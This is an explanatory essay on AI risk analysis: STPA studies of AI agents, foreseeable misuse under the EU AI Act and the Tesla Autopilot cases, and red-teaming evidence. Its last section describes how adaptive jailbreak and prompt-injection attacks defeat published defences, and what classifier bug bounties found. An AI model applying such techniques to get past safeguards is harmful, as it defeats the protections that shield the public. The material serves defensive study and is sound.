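The accounting firm could easily have such a conflict. A team worried about missed deadlines might want the assistant to send files automatically on the last day, while a team worried about theft might want it to hold every message to an unusual address. If the teams work separately, the firm may discover the conflict only after building both features. In a joint analysis, somebody should notice it earlier because both demands concern the same command. The partners would still have to decide which demand takes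 priority.

The car industry has separate standards for malfunctions and cyberattacks, each with its own analysis, and researchers have tried several ways to combine them. *An STPA-based Approach for Systematic Security Analysis* (2020) divides these methods into two groups. Some extend existing safety techniques that work through components, for example by adding each part's vulnerabilities to FMEA's list of faults. Others, including STPA-Sec, start from the whole system and examine how its parts interact. Engineers who already use FMEA will find the extended lists easier, but they can still easily miss problems like the one on the ferry when they go through the parts one at a time.

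Leveson and Thomas report that in every evaluation they describe, STPA found all the causes that the older methods found, plus many others, often involving software, and took much less time and money. Independent comparisons would be more convincing, because Leveson and Thomas helped to develop and spread STPA, and they refer readers to workshops about the method for details. Finding more causes also doesn't show that anyone prevented more harm.

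The evidence on attacks is more limited. *An STPA-based Approach for Systematic Security Analysis* cites a study of self-driving cars that compared STPA-Sec with CHASSIS, another joint method for safety and security. STPA-Sec was stronger on social and organisational causes, while CHASSIS followed flows of information and paid more attention to what misusers and attackers might do. A company worried mainly about hostile outsiders might therefore want to add a method like CHASSIS or an attack tree.

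### What analysts have found in AI systems

In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) applied STPA to an assistant much like the accounting firm's. Their assistant can read a calendar, change events and send email. In their example, a user adds a sensitive medical appointment that clashes with a work meeting. The assistant moves the meeting and mentions the medical appointment in its email to a colleague, even though there is no attacker and every tool works correctly.

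They derived two requirements from the analysis. The assistant must not reveal private details without the user's authorisation, and it must promptly tell everyone affected by a change. They turned these into precise rules, such as one that forbids emailing data to anyone who isn't allowed to see it. A separate program would check every use of a tool against the rules. It would forbid some actions, require others, allow safe ones automatically, and ask the user only when her decision could lead to a real loss.

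Doshi and colleagues prefer this to relying on detectors, because a persistent attacker may need only one success. They tested the rules in Alloy, a language for building small logical models of software, whose analyser tries every possible sequence of steps up to a fixed length. The analyser quickly found a leak in the model without the rules, but found none once the rules were added. The assistant could still move a meeting and notify the people invited with the rules in place.

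That result is strong, but it applies to a small model of the assistant. The rules also depend on labels that mark which data is private and which tools can send it out, and a wrong label would let a leak through. Doshi and colleagues had not yet built the checking program for real tools, though they planned to.

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) studied a larger system, an imaginary AI company whose staff use an AI agent to write the company's own code. They reconstructed its safeguards from public documents. Using STPA, they found that an order to shut down a misbehaving agent could come too late even if every part worked. The people in charge might spot the problem but have to follow a slow procedure, or the warning might be waiting in a queue.

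They also used two related methods, one of which treats a company's published safety policies as if they were early design documents. In the published material, they found a named role with authority to expand the use of a model before an audit, but no matching role with authority to cut it back. They acknowledge that companies may have such a role internally, but outsiders can't check.

The other method looks for ways that ordinary variations in people's work can add up to danger. For example, a human reviewer who receives an agent's code along with the agent's explanation may confirm the explanation instead of checking the code. This method assumes that people and systems are doing their best and not trying to evade the controls, so it's a poor choice for studying attacks.

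The team rejected fault trees and FMEA for this analysis because both trace harm to the failure of individual parts. Their results are possible problems to investigate, since they had no inside data showing that any of them occurs.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) gives the most direct example of a single analysis that covers both accidents and attacks. It applies STPA to tools that use language models to perform hazard analysis. The hazards include an unlogged call to the model, a report emailed with unresolved errors, and a tampered description of the system under study that steers the analysis. An attacker could tamper with the description to make a dangerous product look safe.

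### Labour, judgement and missing probabilities

Not everyone finds STPA as cheap as Leveson and Thomas claim. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which adapts STPA to software with machine learning, calls it labour-intensive and dependent on experts, and says people use it mainly for safety-critical systems such as aircraft. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* describes cost as the main constraint on efforts to use the method from the start of engineering. These accounts are compatible, because STPA may cost less than a full set of fault trees for an aircraft and still cost far more than a small company expects to spend on an email assistant.

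Language models can do some of the hazard analysis. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) claims that language models perform STPA tasks with high accuracy, based on tests with real analyses by engineers and researchers. Carlucci and colleagues used language models to suggest scenarios, but caution that this can skew which scenarios people consider and doesn't guarantee a complete list.

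The results also depend on who does the analysis. Carlucci and colleagues expect that different analysts working from the same documents would draw different control structures and find different hazards. They argue that the method at least records these judgements for others to check. If the accounting firm forgot that its assistant can share links, a reviewer could spot the omission in the diagram, but only if she knew the assistant could do this.

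In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) writes that new analysts may get stuck on the fourth step, and proposes a more formal structure that helps reviewers find gaps. The difficulty matters a lot for security because the analysis considers attackers mainly at that step. A team of accountants and safety engineers could do the first three steps well and then write "someone sends the assistant false information" without knowing how anyone would do it, so they would still need a security specialist.

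Leveson and Thomas describe STPA as a worst-case method and deliberately leave out which outcome is most likely, so analysts don't have to guess how many attacks will come. Analysts can still rank hazards by the losses they lead to, but they can't say how often those losses will occur. The company that sells the hospital its assistant would therefore still have to guess whether closing a route for attackers is worth the extra dosing errors.

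Some harms are also very hard to turn into a rule that a program can check. The accounting firm can compare an address with a list, but the hospital has no such list for the staff member who wants a harmful dose justified. Although an analyst can write "the assistant must not justify a harmful dose", the harm depends on the patient, the drug and what the staff member intends to do with the text. For that request, the hospital would have to rely largely on the model's refusal or on controls elsewhere, such as the limit on the pump.

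## Which misuse must a designer foresee?

A hospital can list dozens of ways people might misuse its dosing assistant. A nurse might paste in the wrong chart, a doctor might use it for children when the developer tested it only on adults, or a staff member might ask it to justify a dose he knows is wrong. Engineers and lawmakers often require the designer to plan only for "reasonably foreseeable misuse", even though such use goes against the instructions.

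The phrase "reasonably foreseeable misuse" comes from standards for physical products, where it mostly meant carelessness and shortcuts. The European Union has since put it into its AI Act. American regulators have applied the same idea to Tesla's Autopilot, which steers the car and controls its speed while the driver is supposed to watch the road. Many drivers didn't, and investigators and juries had to decide how much responsibility Tesla bore for that.

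### From machines to software

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51, is a guide to addressing safety in international standards. It defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that the supplier didn't intend but that can result from "readily predictable human behaviour", including that of children, elderly people and people with disabilities. Electropedia, an online technical dictionary, reproduces the nearly identical definition from the 1999 edition in its entry *reasonably foreseeable misuse* (2013).

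Guide 51 says designers should consider predictable behaviour, even if suppliers complain that customers don't use products as intended. Designers should first try to remove the hazard by changing the product, then add guards, and only then rely on instructions and warnings. The guide recommends this order because guards can fail, people can get round them, and users may not follow instructions.

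For the hospital, the first remedy would be an assistant that takes the chart directly from the record for the patient's bed, so the nurse has nothing to paste. Software that compares the two names would be a guard. A message telling her to check the name would be a warning, and under ISO/IEC's guide the company can't substitute it for the other two.

ISO 12100, the general standard for designing safe machines, has a similar definition and gives examples. People lose concentration, act on reflex when something goes wrong, take the line of least resistance, or feel pressure to keep a machine running. None of them wants to hurt anybody, but some knowingly break the rules, such as a worker who ties back a guard because it slows him down.

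Foreseeable misuse can be deliberate. Serbia's standards institute, ISS, notes in its entry for *reasonably foreseeable misuse* that it "can be intentional or unintentional". Makers of medical devices have a separate category called "abnormal use". The Johner Institute, a consultancy, lists a standard's examples of it: sabotage, grossly negligent use and intentional disregard of safety information. The consultancy illustrates the category with a hospital technician who disables a respirator's safety alarms. This is an odd choice, because people who work with too many alarms predictably switch some off.

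European law applied the idea to machines long before AI. As KAN's *Reasonably foreseeable misuse* explains, the Machinery Directive of 2006 required manufacturers to consider a machine's intended use, abnormal situations such as faults, and how else people could be expected to use it. KAN is a German body that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation.

### What the AI Act requires

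*Article 3* of the AI Act, as published by the European Commission, defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use the provider intends, as stated in its instructions, technical documents, and promotional and sales material. A company that advertises its assistant to every hospital ward would therefore have trouble relying on small print that limits it to adults.

Use outside that purpose counts as foreseeable misuse if it could result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from the system's interaction with other software, such as another company's AI. The mention of other systems is new, and it is sensible because an AI agent may one day paste in the chart. But replacing "readily predictable" with "reasonably foreseeable" makes the definition slightly circular, and someone must still decide what is reasonable.

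The European Commission's *Article 9* sets out the main duty for providers of "high-risk" systems, such as certain AI used in medical devices or hiring. Providers must identify the known and foreseeable risks of the intended use, then evaluate the risks of both intended use and foreseeable misuse, and adopt measures to reduce risks. These measures follow the same order as Guide 51, with design first and information for the deployer last.

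The drafting is untidy, but it is hard to read the Act as letting a provider evaluate the risks of misuse without reducing them. The step that requires measures refers back only to the risks of intended use, so a provider could argue for that reading, but a later paragraph requires it to reduce all the risks it has identified and evaluated. Under *Recital 65*, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, the process should also produce mitigation measures for risks in light of foreseeable misuse. The paragraphs on testing, however, mention only the intended purpose, so a provider could test whether the assistant doses adults correctly without ever testing what it does with a child's chart.

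Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or adequate technical information. It doesn't mention malicious people, but the appliedAI Institute's *Risk Management System*, a guide for engineers, interprets it as requiring a risk assessment for use by a malicious actor. This interpretation isn't binding, though the definition of misuse partly supports it, because malice can be foreseeable human behaviour.

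The European Commission's *Article 15* covers errors and attacks in separate paragraphs. One requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise from interaction with people. Another requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit vulnerabilities to change how a system behaves, and mentions poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes.

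The rules on misuse and errors cover the hurried nurse, and the rule on attackers covers whoever planted text in the patient's record. The staff member who wants a harmful dose justified is harder to place. He is an authorised user, so he may not count as an unauthorised third party even if he jailbreaks the assistant. In that case, the provider's duty depends on whether his behaviour was reasonably foreseeable. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions and in the corresponding ones for general-purpose models.

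Neither article applies yet. Both were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards that would help companies comply were late. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed both articles to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system already on the market before the relevant date generally has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If the system is meant for public authorities, its provider and deployers have until August 2030 to comply.

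The Omnibus also moved machinery, where the idea of foreseeable misuse has a long history, to a list of products that the AI Act applies to mostly through other laws. The European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028. Cars were already on that list, so Article 9 does not directly bind a company that sells driver assistance.

### Weights on the steering wheel

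The car industry divides the same work among several standards. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions in a car's electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction because the system's specification or performance isn't good enough, such as when a camera can't make out a white truck against a bright sky. Its scope explicitly includes reasonably foreseeable misuse and excludes cybersecurity threats. ISO/SAE 21434 covers the management of cybersecurity risk from a vehicle's first concept until it is taken out of service.

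ISO 21448 covers a driver looking at her phone because the car has steered perfectly for an hour, while ISO/SAE 21434 covers a criminal sending false commands to the car's brakes.

A third driver hangs a weight on the steering wheel so that the car registers the weight as his hands. ISO 21448's scope statement excludes deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use, which it calls "feature abuse". ISO/SAE 21434 doesn't exclude him, and an engineer could treat him as an attacker on his own car. But its scope statement doesn't mention owners who bypass a safety feature, so the safety and security teams could each reasonably leave him to the other.

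Yet his behaviour was easy to predict. A company sold a weight for this purpose under the name Autopilot Buddy until the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, told it to stop in 2018. Using the weight looks like foreseeable misuse under Guide 51's definition, which covers predictable behaviour whether or not it is deliberate. A carmaker that strictly followed ISO 21448's scope could ignore the weight even though its own customers were buying it.

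### Autopilot, from the Williston crash to the recall

Most of the Autopilot drivers who crashed had misused the system in more ordinary ways than hanging a weight on the wheel. One of them was Joshua Brown, who died in 2016 when his Tesla hit a truck near Williston, Florida. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of his trip, but the car detected his hands on the wheel for a total of only 25 seconds.

In 2017, the National Transportation Safety Board, which can't order recalls, blamed the crash on both the truck driver's failure to yield and Brown's over-reliance on Autopilot. The board also found that Autopilot's design had contributed by letting Brown disengage from driving for so long and use the system in ways Tesla had warned against. Tesla checked for attention by sensing movements of the steering wheel. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* quotes the board's statement that this "was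 not an effective method of ensuring driver engagement".

The National Transportation Safety Board recommended that carmakers restrict driver-assistance systems to the roads they were designed for and find better ways to tell whether drivers are paying attention. In March 2019, another Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck crossing a highway in Delray Beach, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver, Jeremy Banner. The board again cited the driver's over-reliance on Autopilot and Tesla's design.

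NHTSA had been more lenient with Tesla. In January 2017 it closed its first inquiry into Autopilot without finding a defect, noting that Tesla had considered during development that drivers might get distracted or use Autopilot in unsuitable places. This evidence of diligence helped Tesla at the time, but it also made it hard for the company to claim later that such misuse was a surprise.

The regulator opened a second investigation in August 2021, after a series of Teslas had hit emergency vehicles stopped on the road. It expanded this in June 2022 into an engineering analysis numbered EA22-002, and closed it in April 2024. Investigators looked at 956 reported crashes. They set aside 489, because there was too little information, someone else was at fault, or Autopilot was irrelevant. The other 467 fell into three groups:

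| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver had time to avoid | 211 |
| The Tesla left the road in slippery conditions | 145 |
| The Tesla left the road after the driver had switched off automatic steering by accident | 111 |

NHTSA found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role. It concluded that Autopilot placed few limits on drivers and did little to keep them engaged, and that its name might lead people to expect too much.

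These numbers are counts, not rates per mile, so they don't show that Autopilot is more dangerous than ordinary driving. They are also probably incomplete, because Tesla mostly received data from crashes severe enough to set off an airbag. But the regulator didn't need a rate to show that the misuse was foreseeable, because drivers had been failing to pay attention in much the same way for years.

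In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all those it had sold in the US with Autopilot, though it did not accept NHTSA's analysis. The remedy was a software update that made warnings more prominent, added checks on the driver's attention, and suspended the steering feature for people who repeatedly ignored the warnings.

When NHTSA closed EA22-002, it opened another inquiry, RQ24-009, into whether the recall had worked. Updated cars were still crashing, and NHTSA soon told Tesla it had counted 20 such crashes. It was also concerned that part of the remedy was opt-in and easy for drivers to reverse. Tesla had mostly strengthened the warnings and checks, and had not stopped people from using Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for.

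### The Benavides verdict

In April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at a T-junction and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

McGee had settled with the victims before the case against Tesla went to trial. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found him 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. It set compensation at about $129 million, so Tesla's share was

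$$0.33 \times \$129 \text{ million} \approx \$42.6 \text{ million}$$

The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, which brought the company's total to about $243 million. Tesla asked the trial judge to throw out the verdict or order a new trial, and she refused in February 2026. Tesla had already said it would appeal.

Tesla has a serious argument that the blame belongs to the drivers. It told them in the manual and on the screen to keep their hands on the wheel and stay in control. McGee was speeding with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the car's speed. Tesla said no car in 2019 would have prevented this crash. McGee accepted some of the blame. Juries in two California trials in 2023 had sided with Tesla, and even the Miami jury assigned two thirds of the fault to the driver.

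Tesla has also long said that cars on Autopilot crash less often per mile than other cars. People use Autopilot largely on highways, where crashes per mile are rarer, so the comparison overstates Autopilot's safety. But if cars on Autopilot also crashed less often than other cars on similar roads, restricting Autopilot too much could lead to more deaths.

The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla had let Autopilot run on roads it wasn't designed for, and that the company and its chief executive, Elon Musk, had exaggerated what it could do. McGee testified that he had trusted Autopilot to brake for an obstacle. The warnings he received also didn't apply to Benavides Leon and Angulo, bystanders who had never agreed to any terms of use. Relying on those warnings seems to me the weakest part of Tesla's defence, because a warning can shift responsibility between a company and its customer but can't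 protect a bystander if the customer ignores it.

### What makes misuse foreseeable

Drivers' past behaviour counted most against Tesla, which had known for years before the Key Largo crash that some drivers stopped watching the road. ISO/IEC's guide likewise tells standards writers to use accident data, recall histories and the collective experience of users. It adds that a clean record doesn't necessarily mean the risk is low, so a new kind of misuse may be foreseeable even before it has harmed anyone.

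How easy a misuse is also matters. Looking at a phone takes no skill or preparation, and it becomes more tempting as the car gets better at steering. Hanging a weight on the wheel takes a little effort, and rewriting the car's software takes a lot. Far fewer people will attempt the harder misuses, though a product like Autopilot Buddy can quickly make a difficult one easy.

Marketing affects what users think they are allowed to do. A driver who hears "Autopilot" may reasonably expect more than one who hears "lane-keeping assistance", regardless of the manual. The AI Act takes account of this by including sales material in the definition of a system's intended purpose, so a company can increase its own duties by making bigger claims about its product.

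The cost of prevention also matters. General Motors launched Super Cruise in 2017 with a camera that monitored the driver's eyes, and limited the system to mapped highways. This made it hard for Tesla to argue that better safeguards weren't available at a reasonable price. Guide 51 treats cost-effectiveness as one factor in deciding which risks are tolerable, and calls for that decision to be reviewed when new technology makes improvements affordable.

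These considerations can conflict. A staff member who seeks a justification for a harmful dose needs no technical skill, but there may be no record of anyone doing it, and the company didn't advertise this use. Whether the company should have planned for him then depends heavily on how much harm he could do and how cheaply it could stop him. It could cheaply put a limit on the drug pump, but it may be unable to work out his motives from an ordinary-looking question.

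### Models with no narrow purpose

Tesla sold Autopilot for driving on certain roads, so investigators could compare how drivers used the system with its intended use. A general-purpose model, by contrast, can write a poem, summarise a chart and look for weaknesses in a network. The AI Act defines such a model partly by its ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks, yet it defines misuse as a departure from an intended purpose. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act and GPAI* (2025) says that the concept of intended purpose, taken from product safety law, "sits awkwardly" with products such as ChatGPT and Copilot.

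Providers can write a purpose into their usage policies, but this only partly solves the problem. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* describes a hypothetical case in which Microsoft forbids customers to use Copilot to filter job applications, but someone at a company uses it to screen CVs anyway. The company may then have changed the system's purpose and unknowingly become the provider of a high-risk system.

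Under the amended EU Act, the original provider normally has to help the new one, for example by disclosing known limitations and failure modes. It is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. This exemption gives providers a reason to forbid many uses in writing. But screening CVs is such an obvious use for an office assistant that a ban in the small print looks much like Tesla's warnings. Developers already rely on such terms when they argue in chatbot lawsuits that the user misused the product.

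Evidence of past behaviour works quite well for judging which misuse of a general-purpose model is foreseeable. A provider that runs its model on its own servers can see far more of what its users do than a maker of factory machines can. After the GTG-1002 break-ins, Anthropic could hardly claim that nobody could foresee attackers splitting a job into innocent-looking tasks. But each new model may be able to do things no earlier model could, and there is no history of misuse for those new abilities.

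Ease of misuse may carry over best, because it doesn't depend on a stated purpose. The European Union uses it in a new ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, a problem that drew wide attention because of xAI's chatbot Grok. If a system isn't intended to produce such material, the ban still applies when the output is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Those safeguards must take account of foreseeable misuse, including, according to the regulation's introduction, foreseeable ways of getting round them.

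The ban takes effect on 2 December 2026, a year before the first of the postponed high-risk rules. It can work without reference to a system's intended purpose because lawmakers named the harm themselves. They would have to do this again for every other harm, and most are harder to describe. A sexual image of a real person without her consent is nearly always wrongful, but a network's owner may have asked for a list of its weak points.

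Preventing misuse restricts legitimate users more in some cases than in others. Tesla could have restricted Autopilot to suitable roads without affecting people who used it there. Blocking questions about network security, by contrast, would also shut out honest defenders. So a misuse can be highly foreseeable even when preventing it inside the model would block too much legitimate use.

For the most capable general-purpose models, the AI Act defines "systemic risk" by a model's capabilities and its actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects on matters such as public health and security, without reference to an intended purpose. A developer covered by these rules therefore can't defend itself by saying that its usage policy forbade the harm. Obligations for providers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and enforcement began in August 2026, according to the European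 Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

The older tests work better below that level, for whoever builds a specific product. The company that sells the hospital its assistant knows that nurses will use it in a hurry and that a wrong dose can kill, while the developer of the underlying model may not know that the hospital exists.

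## What can testing show when people adapt to the defences?

Suppose the company that sells the hospital its assistant wants to know how often the assistant suggests a dangerous dose. The company picks 30,000 real charts at random, asks the assistant for a dose for each one, and finds no dangerous answers. The true error rate could still be above zero, because a random sample can easily miss a rare error.

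If the assistant makes a dangerous suggestion with probability $p$ on each chart, the chance of $n$ clean results in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Statisticians commonly take as an upper limit the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 30,000 clean trials, the company can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below about 1 in 10,000. At ten million queries a day, that could mean up to 1,000 dangerous suggestions daily. To lower that limit to one a day, the company would need 30 million clean trials.

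The limit also holds only for charts like those in the sample. If those charts all came from adult wards, the company has learned little about children's charts, and even less about charts that someone writes to cause an error.

### Ten thousand attempts

An attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a 0.1 percent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 10,000 will work is

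$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.99995$$

So a safeguard that stops 99.9 percent of attempts will almost certainly fail against a program that can make 10,000 of them.

Real attempts are rarely independent, and this sometimes helps the defender. If the attacker resends the same text and the model reliably gives the same refusal, the second attempt does not improve the attacker's chance of success. A filter that detects the idea behind an attack may block a thousand rewordings of it. The provider may also ban the account after twenty tries.

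Attackers can learn a little about what the safeguard catches from each refusal, so their hundredth attempt may be much better than their first. Once they find a wording that works, they can reuse it or post it online, where people with no skill can copy it.

An average success rate of 0.1 percent could mean that every attack works one time in a thousand, or that one wording in a thousand works every time. The second case is much worse once somebody finds that wording.

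### Old attacks and new ones

Developers look for such wordings by red teaming, in which people or programs play the attacker and search for failures. The easiest way to test a defence is to replay a fixed set of known attacks. This checks whether an old hole has reopened, but the developer may have built the defence with those attacks in mind. Real attackers will change their approach when they see it fail.

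In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations adapted attacks to each of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences. The defences' designers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero.

The gap appeared with very different kinds of defence:

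- **Extra instructions.** Two defences remind the model of the user's real task or mark which text to trust. Fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1 percent of the time, and adaptive ones more than 95 percent.
- **Training on examples of attacks.** One model trained to resist prompt injection had a reported attack success rate of 2 percent. Adaptive attacks raised it to 96 percent.
- **Filters.** Adaptive attacks got past three of the four filters more than 90 percent of the time, and past the fourth 71 percent of the time.
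- **Hidden checks.** One defence runs a second, secret test to see whether planted text has taken over the model. Attacks succeeded 76 percent of the time without knowledge of this defence, and 95 percent with it.

The original evaluations had mostly reused known attack texts or run general-purpose attack programs without adjusting them to the defence. Nasr and colleagues point out that researchers defending image-recognition systems had already learned, over about a decade, not to rely on such tests.

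People were still the best attackers. More than 500 took part in an online competition, and on a selected subset of the tests they collectively succeeded in every scenario, while an automated search succeeded in 69 percent. Only one of the hundreds of participants had to succeed for a scenario to count, but a released product also faces many people, any one of whom could succeed.

These results don't show how long an attacker would need. Nasr and colleagues assumed the attacker had plenty of computing power, because they were testing whether each defence could be broken, not how many resources that would take. Some attacks also had help that an outsider might lack, such as the filter's confidence score after each attempt. Nasr and colleagues still think filters are worth having, because filters stop unsophisticated attackers.

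### How many hours a safeguard buys

Even if determined experts can get past almost any safeguard, developers can try to make doing so take longer. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, one of two models released six months apart took the institute's experts 40 times as much effort to jailbreak as the other, for certain kinds of malicious request. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as a rise from minutes to several hours in the time needed to find a universal jailbreak, a method that works across many requests. It adds that every system the institute tested could still be bypassed in some way.

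The improvement is uneven. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the institute's Xander Davies says that companies have invested in protecting against some requests, and that others may take his team only about ten minutes to jailbreak. The time also varies between different companies' latest models, from around 30 minutes to around five hours. A developer can therefore publish impressive test results on weapons while people still post offensive output from the same model.

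The hours of expert labour needed to break a defence may also become a less useful measure of its strength. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If a program can search for jailbreaks, an attacker will need money for computing more than time or skill.

Anthropic has published some of the most detailed results on attacker effort. Its safeguard, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), uses separate classifier models to check for forbidden content. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples based on a written "constitution" that lists what is and isn't allowed. In the first version, one classifier checked the user's request and another checked the model's answer.

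*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) improved on this by judging the answer together with the request, because an answer in disguised language may look harmless without the question. To save computing power, the final version first uses a probe, a classifier that takes very little computation and reads the model's internal activity while it writes. The probe sends about 5.5 percent of conversations to a stronger classifier.

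Anthropic paid outside testers to try to get four versions to answer eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a serious weakness if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer.

| Version | Attempts | Serious weaknesses | Weaknesses per million attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
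|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for both together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| A cheap classifier, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version, with the probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version. The one serious weakness took 30 hours to find, and nobody found an attack that produced detailed enough answers to all eight questions.

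This is good evidence that the final version is hard to beat, but weaker evidence that it is harder to beat than the others. If it were no better than the first version, testers would expect to find about 3.7 serious weaknesses in 198,000 attempts, but they would still find one or none about 12 percent of the time. The test conditions also changed, since the versions protected different Claude models and Anthropic altered the questions and rewards along the way.

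Another limit of such tests is that a clean result depends partly on who did the testing. None of the paid testers of the third version found an attack that got answers to all eight questions, but experts working outside the bounty programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

An attack that gets past a safeguard can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two earlier attacks on Claude Opus 4 using hard science questions. The model's accuracy fell from 74 percent to 49 percent with one attack and 32 percent with the other. An attacker who gets wrong answers about a weapon may not make much progress. But the difference between the two attacks suggests that a better one could do less damage to the model's abilities.

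Strict safeguards also turn away honest users. In a trial in December 2025, the final version flagged 0.05 percent, or one in 2,000, of real conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of those may have been dangerous, so the rate of wrongful refusals is probably lower. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the 0.38 percent that Anthropic reported for its first classifiers in 2025. That comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because their own rebuilt copy of the old design refused only 0.073 percent.

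An average over all traffic also doesn't show which users are wrongly flagged most often. Someone who uses Claude to plan a holiday will rarely trigger these classifiers, but a biologist might trigger them every week. The paper reports that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, though it doesn't give a refusal rate for scientists.

### Turning effort into an argument about risk

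A defence that takes thirty hours to get past might deter a bored teenager, but probably not someone who has already set aside months to build a weapon. So the developer needs some way to relate the time it takes to get past a defence to the harm that could follow.

A developer can write a safety case, as companies in transport and energy do. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes two kinds for misuse. The developer can argue either that the model isn't capable enough to help with the harm, or that it is capable but safeguards keep the risk tolerably low.

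It is getting harder for developers to argue that their models are safe because they are incapable of helping someone cause serious harm. By 2025 OpenAI described its models as close to its own high-risk threshold, and Anthropic had already turned on stronger protections for its latest model. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) therefore sets out in detail how an imaginary developer could argue that its safeguards are sufficient. The attacker in this example is a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

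Let $a$ be the number of such attempts per year and $D$ the damage from a success. Let $p(t)$ be the chance of success for someone who spends time $t$ on an attempt, and let $f(t)$ describe how long people are willing to spend. The expected harm per year is then

$$R = aD \int_0^\infty p(t)\, f(t)\, dt$$

The developer estimates $R$ for a world without its assistant, and again for a world with the assistant and its safeguards. The difference is the risk the assistant adds.

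Safeguards reduce that risk by making everything take longer. Suppose the unprotected model answers $Q$ harmful requests a day, and a red team finds that getting $r$ requests past the safeguards takes an extra time $E(r)$. Then

$$p_{\text{protected}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q} + E(r)\right) = p_{\text{unprotected}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

With safeguards in place, the attacker can still reach the same chance of success, but later. Suppose 200 answers give him a 10 percent chance. The unprotected model supplies ten a day, so he needs 20 days. If the safeguards add 40 days, he needs 60. If 20 people a year would persist for 20 days but only two would persist for 60, the expected number of successes a year falls from 2 to 0.2, assuming for simplicity that nobody succeeds sooner.

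A universal jailbreak changes this calculation. The attacker may spend 30 hours finding it, but after that each further request takes almost no effort. Someone who gets the jailbreak from another person avoids the 30 hours as well. This is why companies care much more about universal jailbreaks than about a trick that works on one question.

Detection slows attackers down, because anyone the developer bans has to get a new account and perhaps get past an identity check. Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring this delay separately, because testers who keep losing their accounts would spend too little time testing the other safeguards. In the main test, the developer only tells testers when it would have banned them, and adds time to their score. A second team measures how long it takes to get back in after a ban.

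Safeguards can also get weaker after release, as more people search for holes and share what they find. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the developer keep testing, and promise to fix the safeguards or restrict access within a month of seeing the risk approach its limit. They simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly disabled every safeguard. With their example numbers, the yearly risk took three months to pass the limit, because each attacker still had weeks of work to do. A response within one month would therefore come in time.

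The weakest assumption is that the developer has this long. That may be reasonable for a novice who needs months to make a weapon, but not for computer crime, such as the theft of login tokens that reportedly took about 34 hours. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge the problem and leave fast harms as an open question.

Even for slow harms, the simulation assumes that a published jailbreak doesn't increase the number of attempts. That seems unlikely, since an easy method attracts people who wouldn't have bothered with a hard one. Clymer and colleagues accept that some of their assumptions are false, but say the developer can correct for this by choosing pessimistic numbers. For example, the developer could assume that attempts triple after a jailbreak is published, but there is little evidence on whether that is pessimistic enough.

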